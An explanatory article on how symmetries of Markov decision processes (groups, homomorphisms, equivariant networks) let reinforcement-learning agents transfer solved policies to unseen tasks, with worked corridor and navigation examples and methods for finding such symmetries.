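# Discovering shared symmetries across reinforcement-learning tasks for transfer to unseen tasks

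## What is a symmetry of a decision task?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Most methods learn each new task from scratch, even when it is an altered version of an old one. Reaching for a cup on the left and reaching for a cup on the right are mirror images of the same problem. If an agent could learn from its training tasks which transformations turn one into another, it could reuse a solution in a task it has never tried. Work on this idea builds on algebra from the early 2000s that defines precisely when two situations in a task, or two whole tasks, count as the same.

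### Tasks, policies and values

The usual model of a decision task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P, rewards R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for that step. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, so later rewards count for less.

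A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on. V*(s) is the highest value that any policy can reach from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The two satisfy the Bellman optimality equations:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V*(s′), with the sum over all s′

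V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

A policy is optimal if it takes only actions with the largest Q*. When two actions tie for the largest Q*, there is more than one optimal policy, and these ties are important for symmetry.

Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 in order. Entering cell 1 or cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives no reward, and γ is 0.9. V* is 1 in cells 2 and 4, because the agent can reach a reward in one step. V* is 0.9 in cell 3, because the nearest reward is two steps away in either direction. The agent only acts in cells 2, 3 and 4, so there are six state-action pairs.

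### Groups, orbits and symmetric tasks

The corridor looks the same in a mirror, and group theory describes symmetries of this kind. A group is a set of transformations that contains the identity (the transformation that changes nothing), the inverse of each member, and the composition of any two members. The reflection of the corridor and the identity form a group of two elements, since reflecting twice changes nothing. The quarter turns of a square form a group of four elements, and all rotations about a point form an infinite group.

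A group action is the rule by which each group element h transforms states and the agent's actions, written h·s and h·a. Despite its name, it is not an action the agent takes. In the corridor, the reflection sends cell i to cell 6 − i and swaps left with right. It must change both the cells and the actions. If it changed only the cells, it would match moving left in cell 2, which wins, with moving left in cell 4, which leads back to the middle.

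The orbit of a state or a state-action pair is everything that the group can reach from it, {h·x for all h in the group}. The six pairs of the corridor fall into three orbits:

| Orbit | What the step does | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| (2, left), (4, right) | enters an end cell | 1 |
| (3, left), (3, right) | leaves the middle | 0.9 |
| (2, right), (4, left) | goes back to the middle | 0.81 |

A function F is invariant if transforming its input does not change its output, F(h·x) = F(x). It is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way, F(h·x) = h·F(x). Balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard test task, illustrates both. Mirroring the situation turns a pole falling right into a pole falling left. The expected future reward stays the same, so the value function is invariant, while the correct push changes direction, so the policy is equivariant.

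An MDP has a within-task symmetry if its rewards are invariant and its transitions respect the group:

R(h·s, h·a) = R(s, a)

P(h·s, h·a, h·s′) = P(s, a, s′)

Recent papers use the term "group-invariant MDP" for a task that meets both conditions for every h. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for deterministic transitions. The conditions are strict enough that one box on the left side of a room breaks the room's mirror symmetry, at least near the box. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) deals with such tasks.

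### Why symmetric situations have equal values

In the table Q* is the same for both members of each orbit. This holds in every symmetric MDP, and the proof takes a few lines. It uses value iteration, the procedure that computes Q* by applying the Bellman equation over and over. Start with Q₀(s, a) = R(s, a), let Vₘ(s) be the largest Qₘ(s, a) over the actions, and set

Qₘ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) Vₘ(s′).

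With bounded rewards and γ below 1, these functions converge to Q*. Q₀ is invariant because R is. Now suppose Qₘ is invariant. Then Vₘ is too, because h only reorders the actions, which does not change the maximum. When the formula for Qₘ₊₁ is evaluated at (h·s, h·a), the reward term equals R(s, a). Since h also only reorders the states, the sum can run over h·s′ instead of s′, and each term P(h·s, h·a, h·s′) Vₘ(h·s′) equals P(s, a, s′) Vₘ(s′). So Qₘ₊₁(h·s, h·a) = Qₘ₊₁(s, a). By induction, every Qₘ is invariant, and so is the limit Q*.

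In the corridor, Q₀ is 1 for the two steps that enter an end cell and 0 for the rest. The first update raises both steps out of the middle to 0.9, and the second raises both steps back to the middle to 0.81, after which nothing changes. Members of an orbit always change together, so an agent that knew the reflection could store three numbers instead of six. In general, a method that starts from an invariant function and makes no approximation error keeps the function invariant at every update and ends at an optimum (*Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances*, 2025).

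It follows that if a is a best action in s, then h·a is a best action in h·s, so h maps the set of best actions in s onto the set of best actions in h·s. A policy that chooses uniformly at random among the best actions is therefore equivariant, meaning π(h·a | h·s) = π(a | s), and it is optimal because it never takes an inferior action. Yeung, Kissinger and Cornish (2026) give a compact proof along these lines in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning for Clifford Quantum Circuit Synthesis*. In the corridor, this policy goes left in cell 2, goes right in cell 4, and chooses either direction with equal probability in cell 3.

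That coin toss is necessary because no deterministic policy can be equivariant here. The reflection leaves cell 3 where it is and swaps the two actions, so the equation π*(h·s) = h·π*(s) would require left = right in cell 3. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless lists this equation as a property of the optimal policy, with π* a function that returns one action. Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, offer a proof that a deterministic equivariant optimal policy always exists. They put the actions in a fixed order, pick the earliest of the best ones, and assume that the symmetry preserves the order, but a left-right swap reverses it. Their proof for random policies is sound, and the deterministic statement also holds if, in every state, some best action is unchanged by all the transformations that leave that state unchanged.

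Continuous actions don't remove the problem. If the agent in the middle of the corridor could choose any step from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the only choice that equals its own mirror image would be 0, which is standing still. A Gaussian policy, the common choice in robot control, would be equivariant there only if its mean were 0. An agent that always steps left from the middle loses no reward, so its policy is optimal without being equivariant. Zhen and colleagues probably avoid most of the harm in practice, because they impose the symmetry as a penalty during training and reduce its weight linearly to zero.

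### Homomorphisms and lifting

If matching situations have matching values, it should be possible to merge them and solve a smaller task. The tool for this is the MDP homomorphism, which Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, introduced. It maps an MDP onto another, the abstract MDP, by means of a state map f and, for each state s, an action map gₛ that renames the actions available in s as actions available in f(s). Several states may go to one abstract state, and several actions to one abstract action. Two equations have to hold for all states s and t and all actions a:

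P′(f(s), gₛ(a), f(t)) = Σ P(s, a, u), with the sum over all states u for which f(u) = f(t)

R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

Here P′ and R′ belong to the abstract MDP. The rewards must agree exactly, but the transition probabilities need to agree only after summing over the states that f merges.

For the corridor, f maps cells 2 and 4 to one abstract state, "edge", cell 3 to "middle", and both end cells to "finished". The action maps send left in cell 2 and right in cell 4 to "out", right in cell 2 and left in cell 4 to "in", and both steps from cell 3 to "go". The sum in the transition equation matters for cell 3, where a left step always leads to cell 2 and a right step always leads to cell 4. Summing over cells 2 and 4 gives both steps probability 1 of reaching "edge".

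Solving the abstract corridor is trivial: take "out" at the edge and "go" in the middle. Lifting turns this solution back into a policy for the original task. The lifted policy takes the probability that the abstract policy gives to an abstract action and shares it equally among the original actions that map to it:

π(a | s) = π′(gₛ(a) | f(s)) ÷ (number of actions in s that gₛ sends to gₛ(a))

Left in cell 2 and right in cell 4 each get probability 1, and the two steps from cell 3 get one half each, which is the coin toss again. Ravindran and Barto proved that lifting an optimal abstract policy always yields an optimal policy. They use the induction above in a more general setting to show that Q*(s, a) equals the abstract Q* at (f(s), gₛ(a)), so the original actions that map to a best abstract action are also best. They also warn that equal optimal values are not enough to justify merging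 two states, since the policies that achieve those values may be unrelated.

Having a separate action map for every state allows two states to be merged even when their matching actions have different names. Before 2001, the standard way of shrinking an MDP, due to Thomas Dean and Robert Givan, merged two states only if actions of the same name had the same effect in both, so it keeps cells 2 and 4 apart. Joosten (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, points out that it also fails to merge rotated and reflected positions in tic-tac-toe and Go, only because of how the moves are named.

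When f and all the gₛ are one-to-one, the homomorphism is an isomorphism. The two MDPs are then the same task with different labels, and relabelling the states and actions turns a policy for either one into a policy for the other. An isomorphism from an MDP to itself is an automorphism. Composing two automorphisms gives another, and each has an inverse, so the automorphisms of an MDP form a group, called its symmetry group. The corridor's symmetry group has two members, the identity and the reflection.

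Every group of automorphisms gives a homomorphism that merges its orbits, but some homomorphisms do not come from any group. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. The only action in the start state leads to one of three states A, B and C, and from each of these the next step earns a reward of 1 and reaches the goal. If the three states have probability 1/3 each, any permutation of them is a symmetry. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the only symmetry is the identity, but merging A, B and C is still valid and gives exactly the same abstract MDP. A method that searches only for groups will miss reductions like this one. Ravindran thinks that in practice most useful reductions do come from symmetries, which are also easier to spot.

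The optimal policy can also be symmetric when the rewards are not. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a bonus of 0.45 for stepping from cell 3 to cell 2 and a penalty of 0.5 for any step out of cell 2. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so the two cancel after discounting, and the best actions in every cell stay the same. But the rewards no longer match under reflection, so the task no longer meets the definition of symmetry. Joosten calls such a symmetry hidden and recovers it by first rewriting the rewards in a way that preserves the optimal policies. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) also distinguishes symmetry of the MDP from symmetry of the optimal policy. Anyone who tries to discover symmetries from data has to decide which of the two to look for.

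### From algebra to neural networks

Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*, defined symmetry through equivalence relations on states and on state-action pairs, and showed that a symmetric MDP has a symmetric optimal action-value function. Ravindran and Barto's report, published in September of the same year, borrowed its notion of homomorphism from the theory of finite-state machines. Joosten treats the two definitions as equivalent. Most of the early work assumed a task small enough to list state by state, with known transitions and rewards. Even under these assumptions, finding the symmetries is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, as Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008) proved in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*.

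Deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies and values with neural networks, needed a different approach, because its tasks have far too many states to list. In 2020 van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, turned the problem round. They assumed that the designer already knows the symmetry, and they built it into the weights of the network. Let the matrix Lₕ transform the input of a layer and Kₕ its output. A layer with weight matrix W is equivariant if KₕW = WLₕ for every h in the group. To find such matrices, van der Pol and colleagues average an arbitrary W over the group:

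S(W) = (1 / size of the group) × Σ Kₕ⁻¹ W Lₕ, with the sum over all h

The average always satisfies the condition, and averaging leaves a matrix that already satisfies it unchanged. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs that a reflection swaps, averaging makes the two diagonal weights equal and the two off-diagonal weights equal, leaving two free weights instead of four. In general, the method averages many random matrices, extracts a basis from the results, and trains only the coefficients of that basis. Stacking equivariant layers with suitable nonlinear functions between them gives an equivariant network.

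Van der Pol and colleagues tested equivariant networks on pole balancing with a reflection, on a 7-by-7 grid where the agent chases prey, with the four quarter turns as the group, and on the video game Pong with an up-down flip. They ran 25, 20 and 15 random seeds respectively. The equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary ones in all three tasks. In Pong they also beat data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network with mirrored copies of its experience. The Pong runs cover only the first 15 million frames, while a typical run has 50 to 200 million, so they are evidence about early learning speed, not final scores. On a fourth task, the game Breakout, the advantage was much smaller.

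Researchers have since applied networks of this kind to harder problems. Yeung and colleagues trained one to build Clifford circuits, a class of quantum circuits, from as few two-qubit gates as possible. Qubits are interchangeable, so renumbering them should only renumber the gates in the answer. With six qubits, this gives a symmetry group of 720 elements. Their agent found the known optimum for 995 of 1,003 benchmark circuits in three hours, while the best earlier method found 982 in 217 hours. It is hard to say how much of that margin is due to the symmetry, because the agent also used a training curriculum of gradually harder circuits and a search over many candidate solutions. The researchers supplied the symmetry, since they knew before training that qubits are interchangeable, just as van der Pol and colleagues knew that Pong looks the same upside down.

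## What can several tasks share, and what follows for a new task?

Building a symmetry into an agent's network helps the agent learn a single task from fewer trials. Whether the symmetry also helps with an unseen task depends on what it connects. People use "shared symmetry" for at least four situations, and an agent can reuse a solved task's policy in only some of them.

### Four kinds of sharing

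Pole-balancing tasks with poles of different lengths all have the same within-task symmetry, the mirror reflection. An agent that knows this can use the equivariant network of van der Pol and colleagues on each task and learn from somewhat less experience. But the reflection turns a short pole leaning left into a short pole leaning right, never into a long pole, so it can't convert a policy for one length into a policy for another.

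A group can instead map the tasks onto one another. Suppose the five-cell corridor has a reward only at its right end, so that entering cell 5 gives 1, entering cell 1 gives 0, and either one ends the episode. The best policy always steps right, and V* is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 2, 3 and 4. The reflection is not a symmetry of this task, because it matches the step into cell 5 with the step into cell 1, which has a different reward. The identity is the only symmetry, since the three cells have different values and so do the two steps from each cell. Moving the reward to the left end reverses the order of the values, and the reflection maps each version exactly onto the other. The two versions therefore form one orbit under a between-task symmetry, although neither has a symmetry of its own besides the identity.

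Larger families may have several orbits. In *Continual Vision-based Reinforcement Learning with Group Symmetries*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) use the term "task group" for tasks that rotations or reflections turn into one another, such as closing a drawer on the left or on the right of a robot. They used sixteen simulated robot tasks in four groups: closing drawers, pressing buttons, sliding plates and reaching for goals. Their method keeps one policy per group. No rotation or reflection turns closing a drawer into pressing a button, so an agent has to solve at least one task in each orbit.

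Sometimes only the dynamics are symmetric. A car steers the same way at any position and heading, but a parking reward depends on where the parking spot is. *Exploiting Symmetry in Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Asymmetric Rewards* (Sonmez, Junnarkar and Arcak, 2024) studies this case, in which an agent can reuse what it has learned about how the car moves but not its policy. Whether this case or the previous one applies depends on what the transformation moves. If it moves the spot along with the car, and the lot contains nothing else, the reward stays the same and all the parking tasks belong to one orbit.

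Finally, one task may map onto another, or several tasks onto one abstract MDP, without any symmetry group. *ASPECT* (2026) splits each state into a part that the old and new tasks share and a part that differs, and assumes a map that replaces the differing part with something from the old task. For example, if an agent has learned to open a door with a red key, the map might replace a blue key with a red one, so the agent acts as if the key were red. *ASPECT*'s definition omits the sum over merged states in Ravindran and Barto's transition equation. Without this sum, the next-state probabilities add up to more than 1 whenever the map merges two values that can both occur in the next state, so the definition as written only fits one-to-one replacements.

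A single map of this kind doesn't help with the next task, but a group does. For example, if two training goals on a circle differ by a 30-degree rotation, repeating that rotation alone reaches twelve goals.

### The transfer rule

Let z be a variable that names the task, and let z₀ be the base task, which the agent has already solved. Write Lₕ for the effect of a group element h on states and Kₕ for its effect on actions. Suppose that some h takes task z to the base task, so that for all states and actions

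R(s, a; z) = R(Lₕs, Kₕa; z₀)

P(s, a, s′; z) = P(Lₕs, Kₕa, Lₕs′; z₀)

These are the conditions for a within-task symmetry, except that the two sides now refer to different tasks. The proof by value iteration therefore carries over: the starting functions Q₀ = R match by the first equation, and every update preserves the match. In the limit, Q*(s, a; z) = Q*(Lₕs, Kₕa; z₀). An action a is therefore best in state s of the new task exactly when Kₕa is best in state Lₕs of the base task. For a policy that returns one action, this gives the transfer rule:

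π(s; z) = Kₕ⁻¹ π(Lₕs; z₀)

The agent transforms its state into a state of the base task, looks up the action that the base policy chooses there, and maps that action back to the new task. For example, when the corridor's reward is on the left, the reflection maps cell 2 to cell 4, where the base policy chooses right, and mapping back gives left. For a stochastic policy, the rule is π(a | s; z) = π(Kₕa | Lₕs; z₀). For continuous actions, the right-hand side is also multiplied by |det Kₕ|, which is 1 for rotations and reflections. Any optimal base policy works, even when several actions tie for best, because the rule maps every optimal base action to an optimal action of the new task.

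Nitschke and Talebi (2026) prove this as Lemma 1 of *Hereditary Geometric Meta-RL*. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses the same construction for teams of agents, defining the "pushforward" of a policy along an isomorphism between two problems. If the isomorphism is an automorphism, the pushforward is a policy for the same problem, which is the within-task case.

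In *Where Does the Symmetry Break?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to a robot policy that inserts a part into a vertical hole and took about three days of simulation to train. To use the policy on a tilted hole without changing the network's weights, they describe positions relative to the hole, so that the hole looks vertical, and rotate the resulting actions back. In simulation, starting from just above the hole, the policy succeeded in 91% of attempts on the vertical hole. Tilting the hole away from the robot by 15, 30 and 45 degrees lowered this to 89%, 73% and 45%. The transition equation fails here because the base of the arm stays on the table and gravity still points down. When Huang and colleagues corrected the simulation for the arm and for the direction of the loads on its hand, success at 45 degrees rose to 87%. So most of the loss came from this failure of the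 equation, and little from the network.

### One larger task

A between-task symmetry of the family is also an ordinary within-task symmetry of one larger MDP, whose state (s, z) includes the task variable z. The variable z never changes during an episode, and the group transforms both parts of the state, h·(s, z) = (h·s, h·z). Everything known about within-task symmetries therefore applies to between-task symmetries.

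The two one-reward corridors together have twelve state-action pairs, which the reflection groups into six orbits. Each orbit contains one pair from each corridor, so an agent that knows Q* in one corridor knows it in both. In the pole-balancing family, by contrast, each orbit lies within a single task.

Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, apply this argument to tasks that differ in their goal. They treat a state and a goal as one combined state and use the result for a single symmetric MDP from *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The value function is therefore invariant, and the policy equivariant, when the state and goal rotate together. As in the first section, the claim about the policy needs some care when several actions tie for best.

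They built eight rotations into their networks and tested them on simulated robot arms, with three or four random seeds per setting. After training on five recorded demonstrations of reaching, the equivariant version succeeded 90% of the time and the ordinary version 57%. On pushing an object, with fifty demonstrations, the success rates were 47% and 41%. The demonstrations came from policies trained with the equivariant method, which may favour it a little. In a separate comparison without demonstrations, one of the ordinary networks did best on a bin task, probably because the goal there hardly moves, and a symmetry between goals is of little use when the goals are nearly the same.

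Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) show in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* that a family of tasks can be merged without loss into one MDP if the observations contain everything that affects rewards and transitions. In the merged MDP, the task determines only the starting state.

If the agent can't see the task, the symmetry still holds but is harder to use. In *Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained walking robots to cope with failed joints. A robot with a broken left-front knee mirrors one with a broken right-front knee, but neither has a sensor that shows which joint has failed. Bao and colleagues ran a four-legged robot only with failures in the left-front leg and used symmetry to generate the data for the other legs. Networks without memory became overcautious and did worse on the left-front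 failures than networks that never saw the mirrored data. Networks with memory, which can infer from recent movements what is broken, did about as well as networks that had practised with failures in all legs.

### A navigation task in numbers

Nitschke and Talebi illustrate the transfer rule with an agent that starts at the origin of a plane and has to reach a goal z on the unit circle. An action is a displacement, so the next state is s + a. The reward is the negative squared distance to the goal, −‖s − z‖². The optimal policy is to step straight to the goal, a = z − s.

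Let the base goal be (1, 0) and the new goal (0, 1). The transformation from the new task to the base task is a quarter turn clockwise, which takes (x, y) to (y, −x) and so takes the new goal to the base goal. It satisfies both conditions. Rotation preserves distances, so the distance from s to the new goal equals the distance from the rotated s to the base goal. Rotating s + a also gives the same result as rotating s and a separately and then adding them.

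Suppose the agent stands at (0.5, 0) in the new task.

1. The clockwise turn takes its state to (0, −0.5).
2. The base policy heads for (1, 0) from there, along (1, 0.5).
3. The anticlockwise turn maps this action back to (−0.5, 1).

Adding (−0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0) gives (0, 1), the new goal. If the agent skipped the last step and moved along (1, 0.5), it would land at (1.5, 0.5), farther from the goal than it started.

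The navigation task also has a within-task symmetry, which is easy to confuse with the map between tasks. Rotating the plane about the goal leaves a single task unchanged. For example, a quarter turn anticlockwise about the base goal (1, 0) takes (0.5, 0) to (1, −0.5). Both points are half a unit from the goal, so the reward is −0.25 at each. A quarter turn about the origin takes (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), where the base task's reward is −1.25. Rotation about the origin is therefore not a symmetry of the base task, although it does map one task to another.

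There can be more than one map between two tasks. Sliding the whole plane by (1, −1) also takes the new goal to the base goal. It moves the agent's state from (0.5, 0) to (1.5, −1), where the base policy chooses (−0.5, 1), and the agent can use this action in the new task without mapping it back. The slide equals a clockwise quarter turn about the origin followed by an anticlockwise quarter turn about the base goal. In general, a between-task map followed by any within-task symmetry of the base task is another between-task map.

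With an exact base policy, the choice between the rotation and the slide makes no difference, but with a learned one it can. An agent that always started at the origin has practised mainly on the way from there to (1, 0). The rotation leaves the origin fixed, so the new task also starts where the agent has practised. The slide moves the starting point to (1, −1), which the agent may never have visited. But slides work for every goal in the plane, while rotations about the origin only reach goals at the same distance from it.

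### Why symmetry reaches further than smoothness

Most methods for families of tasks rely on smoothness, the assumption that similar tasks have similar solutions. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can handle new ones quickly. In a common design, a network maps each task to a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the policy takes as an extra input.

Smoothness does come with guarantees. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, show that if rewards and transition probabilities change at most at the rates Lᵣ and Lₚ per unit of distance between tasks, the performance of a fixed policy changes by at most

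Lᵣ ÷ (1 − γ) + γ Lₚ Rmax ÷ (1 − γ)²

per unit, where Rmax is the largest possible reward. For γ = 0.9 this is 10 Lᵣ + 90 Lₚ Rmax, so the guarantee is weak unless the tasks are very close together.

Suppose an agent in the navigation task goes to the training goal nearest its actual goal and stays there. At every step it loses the squared distance between the two. Keeping this loss below 0.01 requires every possible goal to lie within about 5.7 degrees of a training goal, which takes 32 training goals around the circle. If the goals lie on a sphere in three dimensions, it takes at least 400. An agent that knows the rotations needs one solved task in either case.

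The distance between tasks can also mislead. Cho and colleagues measure it by how much performance a controller loses when moved from one task to the other. They point out that moving a box left to right and moving it right to left can be far apart on this measure if the controllers don't exploit the symmetry.

However, going to the nearest training goal is a crude use of smoothness, so the comparison makes symmetry look better than it should. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train on a single task and extrapolate linearly, using the derivatives of rewards and transitions with respect to the task variable. They prove that the error in the Q-function for a fixed policy then grows with the square of the distance between tasks. In the navigation task, their approach should find the exact optimal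 policy for every goal, because the linear approximation of −‖s − z‖² around the training goal z₀ omits only −‖z − z₀‖², which doesn't depend on the state or the action and so can't affect which action is best. But the agent has to know how the reward would change if the goal moved, and it usually can't observe this by practising on one goal.

Nitschke and Talebi criticize embeddings that a network learns from experience, without such derivatives. Many methods use contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of trajectories from the same task together and pushes those from different tasks apart. At the ideal optimum, all training tasks are equally far apart. Four goals spaced evenly around the circle would become the corners of a tetrahedron, and the agent could not tell from the embedding that (1, 0) lies next to (0, 1) and opposite (−1, 0). They acknowledge that training in practice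 departs from this ideal and may keep some of the larger structure, but they consider this hard to control.

Symmetry is also limited, because it only relates tasks in the same orbit. For example, no rotation about the origin takes a goal at distance 1 to a goal at distance 1.05, but an agent that relies on smoothness would probably do quite well on the second goal.

### Hereditary geometry

Nitschke and Talebi define a family of tasks as having a hereditary geometry if its tasks can be described by a variable z and there is a Lie group (a group whose elements vary smoothly, such as all rotations) for which the transfer rule gives every task's optimal policy from the base task's. They also require the group action to be linear, meaning that after a suitable smooth and invertible change of coordinates, each Lₕ and each Kₕ is a matrix with positive determinant.

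The definition refers only to optimal policies, so it also covers families of tasks whose optimal policies match even if their rewards do not. But requiring a positive determinant rules out many reflections. In a continuous version of the one-reward corridor, the reflection multiplies both the position and the step by −1, a one-by-one matrix whose determinant is −1 in any coordinates. So this reflection, one of the simplest symmetries between tasks, does not count as a hereditary geometry, although the transfer rule works for it.

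Lemma 1 shows that the two equations for rewards and transitions are sufficient for a hereditary geometry. Theorem 1 is meant to explain why task families with this geometry should be common. It derives the geometry from the symmetries within each task, under three assumptions.

The family has to be one orbit of a Lie group that is connected and compact (roughly, closed and bounded, as the rotations are). The tasks must also have compatible symmetries. Each must be symmetric under the same group N, though each may apply N in its own coordinates. In the navigation task N consists of the rotations, and each task applies them after subtracting its own goal, φ(s) = s − z. Compatibility means that the coordinates φ of a new task and φ₀ of the base task are related by

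φ = J̃ φ₀ J⁻¹

where J and J̃ are transformations that an element of N induces on the original and on the new coordinates. Also, applying J̃, then that element of N, then J̃⁻¹ must again amount to an element of N. In the navigation task J and J̃ are both the rotation B that takes the base goal to the new goal, and indeed B(B⁻¹s − z₀) = s − z.

The remaining assumption is the paper's condition (10). For some element of N, acting as the matrix L̃ in the task's own coordinates, the optimal policies satisfy

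π*(s; z) = π*(M(s); z₀), with M(s) = J⁻¹ φ⁻¹ L̃ φ(s)

The proof substitutes the compatibility equation into M and gets M(s) = φ₀⁻¹ (J̃⁻¹ L̃ J̃) φ₀ J⁻¹ s. The part in brackets is an element of N, so M applies J⁻¹ and then a within-task symmetry of the base task. Since the base policy is equivariant under that symmetry, its action at M(s) equals its action at J⁻¹s after the matching transformation. This is the transfer rule with Lₕ = J⁻¹. (The paper's last line defines Kₕ as the inverse of the one in Lemma 1, so it is safer to take Kₕ from the reward and transition equations.)

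Condition (10) already contains most of this conclusion. Under it, the optimal policy of the new task is the base policy at a transformed state, which is a transfer rule that leaves the actions unchanged. In the navigation task, M(s) is s − z + z₀, the slide from the worked example. Slides satisfy the definition of a hereditary geometry by themselves, since taking the exponential of each coordinate turns a slide into multiplication by a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The theorem adds that rotations can replace the slides. This helps a learner, which then has to search over one angle instead of an unbounded displacement in two directions. But because the theorem assumes transfer, it doesn't show that symmetric tasks lead to it.

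Condition (10) is also hard to check, because it involves the optimal policy of the task the agent has not solved yet. The equations in Lemma 1 involve only rewards and transitions, which an agent can estimate from a modest amount of experience. The paper's learning method starts from these equations.

Transfer also doesn't require within-task symmetries. Suppose every navigation task has a crate halfway between the origin and the goal, turned to face the goal. Rotating the plane about the goal moves the crate, so the individual tasks lose their rotational symmetry and Theorem 1, with N as the rotations, no longer applies. But rotating the plane about the origin still maps one task's goal and crate onto another's, so by Lemma 1, solving one task is still enough to solve them all.

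## How can a mapping between two tasks be found?

An agent that has solved a base task, and has a map from a new task to the base task, can apply the transfer rule immediately. Finding the map is the difficult part, and how difficult it is depends on whether the agent knows the complete transitions and rewards of both tasks, has a rough idea of which parts correspond, or has only recordings of what happened in each.

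### When the agent knows both tasks completely

Narayanamurthy and Ravindran's proof that finding symmetries is as hard as comparing graphs also provides a way to find them. It turns an MDP into a graph, a set of vertices joined by arrows, which existing software can search for symmetries.

1. Make every state a vertex, and draw an arrow from u to v if some action can lead from u to v.
2. For each arrow, list the probability of the transition under each action, and list the rewards in the same way. Sort both lists, so that the names of the actions no longer matter, and encode them as one number, the arrow's weight.
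3. Let a graph solver find the permutations of the vertices that leave all weights unchanged.
4. For each such permutation f, recover the relabelling of the actions. An action in u can match an action in f(u) only if the rewards agree and, for every v, the first leads to v as often as the second leads to f(v).

In the corridor with rewards at both ends, the arrows from cell 2 to cell 1 and from cell 4 to cell 5 get the same weight, and the solver returns the reflection. Only left leads from cell 2 to cell 1, and only right leads from cell 4 to cell 5, so the reflection must map left to right.

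Sorting can lose information that step 4 does not restore. Suppose one action in state u leads to v₁ or v₂ with equal probability, another leads to v₃ or v₄, and the four next states are otherwise alike. All four arrows get the same weight, so the solver may return the swap of v₂ and v₃, which no relabelling of the two actions can match. Discarding such permutations is not enough, because a solver returns only a few members of the group, from which the others follow by composition. If it returns the swaps of v₁ with v₂, v₂ with v₃, and v₃ with v₄, then discarding the middle one also loses the exchange of the first two states with the last two, which is a true symmetry. The usual remedy is to give every state-action pair its own vertex, coloured by its reward, with weighted arrows to the possible next states. The permutations that preserve this larger graph are exactly the symmetries of the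 MDP, so the theorem holds.

The connection also holds in the other direction, because any graph can be written as a simple MDP. A fast method for finding symmetries would therefore also give a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. In 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm for this problem whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. No polynomial-time algorithm seems to have been found yet. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by October 7, has an entry on Weisfeiler–Leman refinement, a technique related to those in practical solvers, but none on graph isomorphism itself.

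In practice, solvers are often fast. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran ran one called nauty on square grids with goals in two opposite corners, and it found groups of up to four equivalent positions. Merging the positions in each group made the task much quicker to solve. Finding the symmetries took almost half of the time saved, but they could still solve a grid about twice as large in the same time.

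Their other test was a soccer game on a grid, in which an attacker tries to get past a defender who moves at random. They expected a mirror symmetry, but the search found none, because a collision always reset the game to the same lopsided starting position. After they changed the reset to choose between that position and its mirror image, the symmetry appeared. The search also found symmetries they had not thought of. For example, moving north and standing still have the same effect next to the northern wall. But the number of states grows quickly with two players, and nauty reached its size limit on an 11-by-10 grid, which has 11,990 states.

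### Why homomorphisms are easier to find

Homomorphisms are more general than symmetries, yet partition refinement can find them in polynomial time. The method starts with blocks that are too large and splits them. Ravindran adapted it from earlier work on merging states.

1. Put all state-action pairs with the same reward into one block.
2. Put two states into one block if their actions fall into the same blocks of pairs.
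3. If two pairs in a block have different total probabilities of reaching some block of states, split them up.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In the corridor, step 1 separates the two moves that enter an end cell from the other four. Step 2 then groups cells 2 and 4 together and leaves cell 3 alone. Step 3 separates the moves out of cell 3 from the moves back to the middle, because the former reach the block {2, 4} and the latter reach the block {3}. Nothing splits after that, and the three blocks of pairs are the three orbits from the first section. The method is fast because every round adds at least one block, and there can't be more blocks than pairs.

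Narayanamurthy and Ravindran first tried to find a similar method for symmetries. This is difficult because step 3 adds up probabilities over a whole block, which requires knowing only which states are in the block. A symmetry f has to preserve the probability of reaching each single state t, and checking this requires f(t), but f is not yet known. For example, suppose there is a ring of six rooms and a separate ring of three, where the agent can step either way round and every step has the same reward. Refinement leaves all nine rooms in one block. This is right for choosing actions, since no room is better than another, but no symmetry maps a room in the large ring to a room in the small one.

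For transfer, one can place the old and new tasks side by side as a single MDP and refine a partition of their combined states. With the two one-reward corridors, this puts cell 2 of one in the same block as cell 4 of the other, so the agent can copy Q* from the solved corridor.

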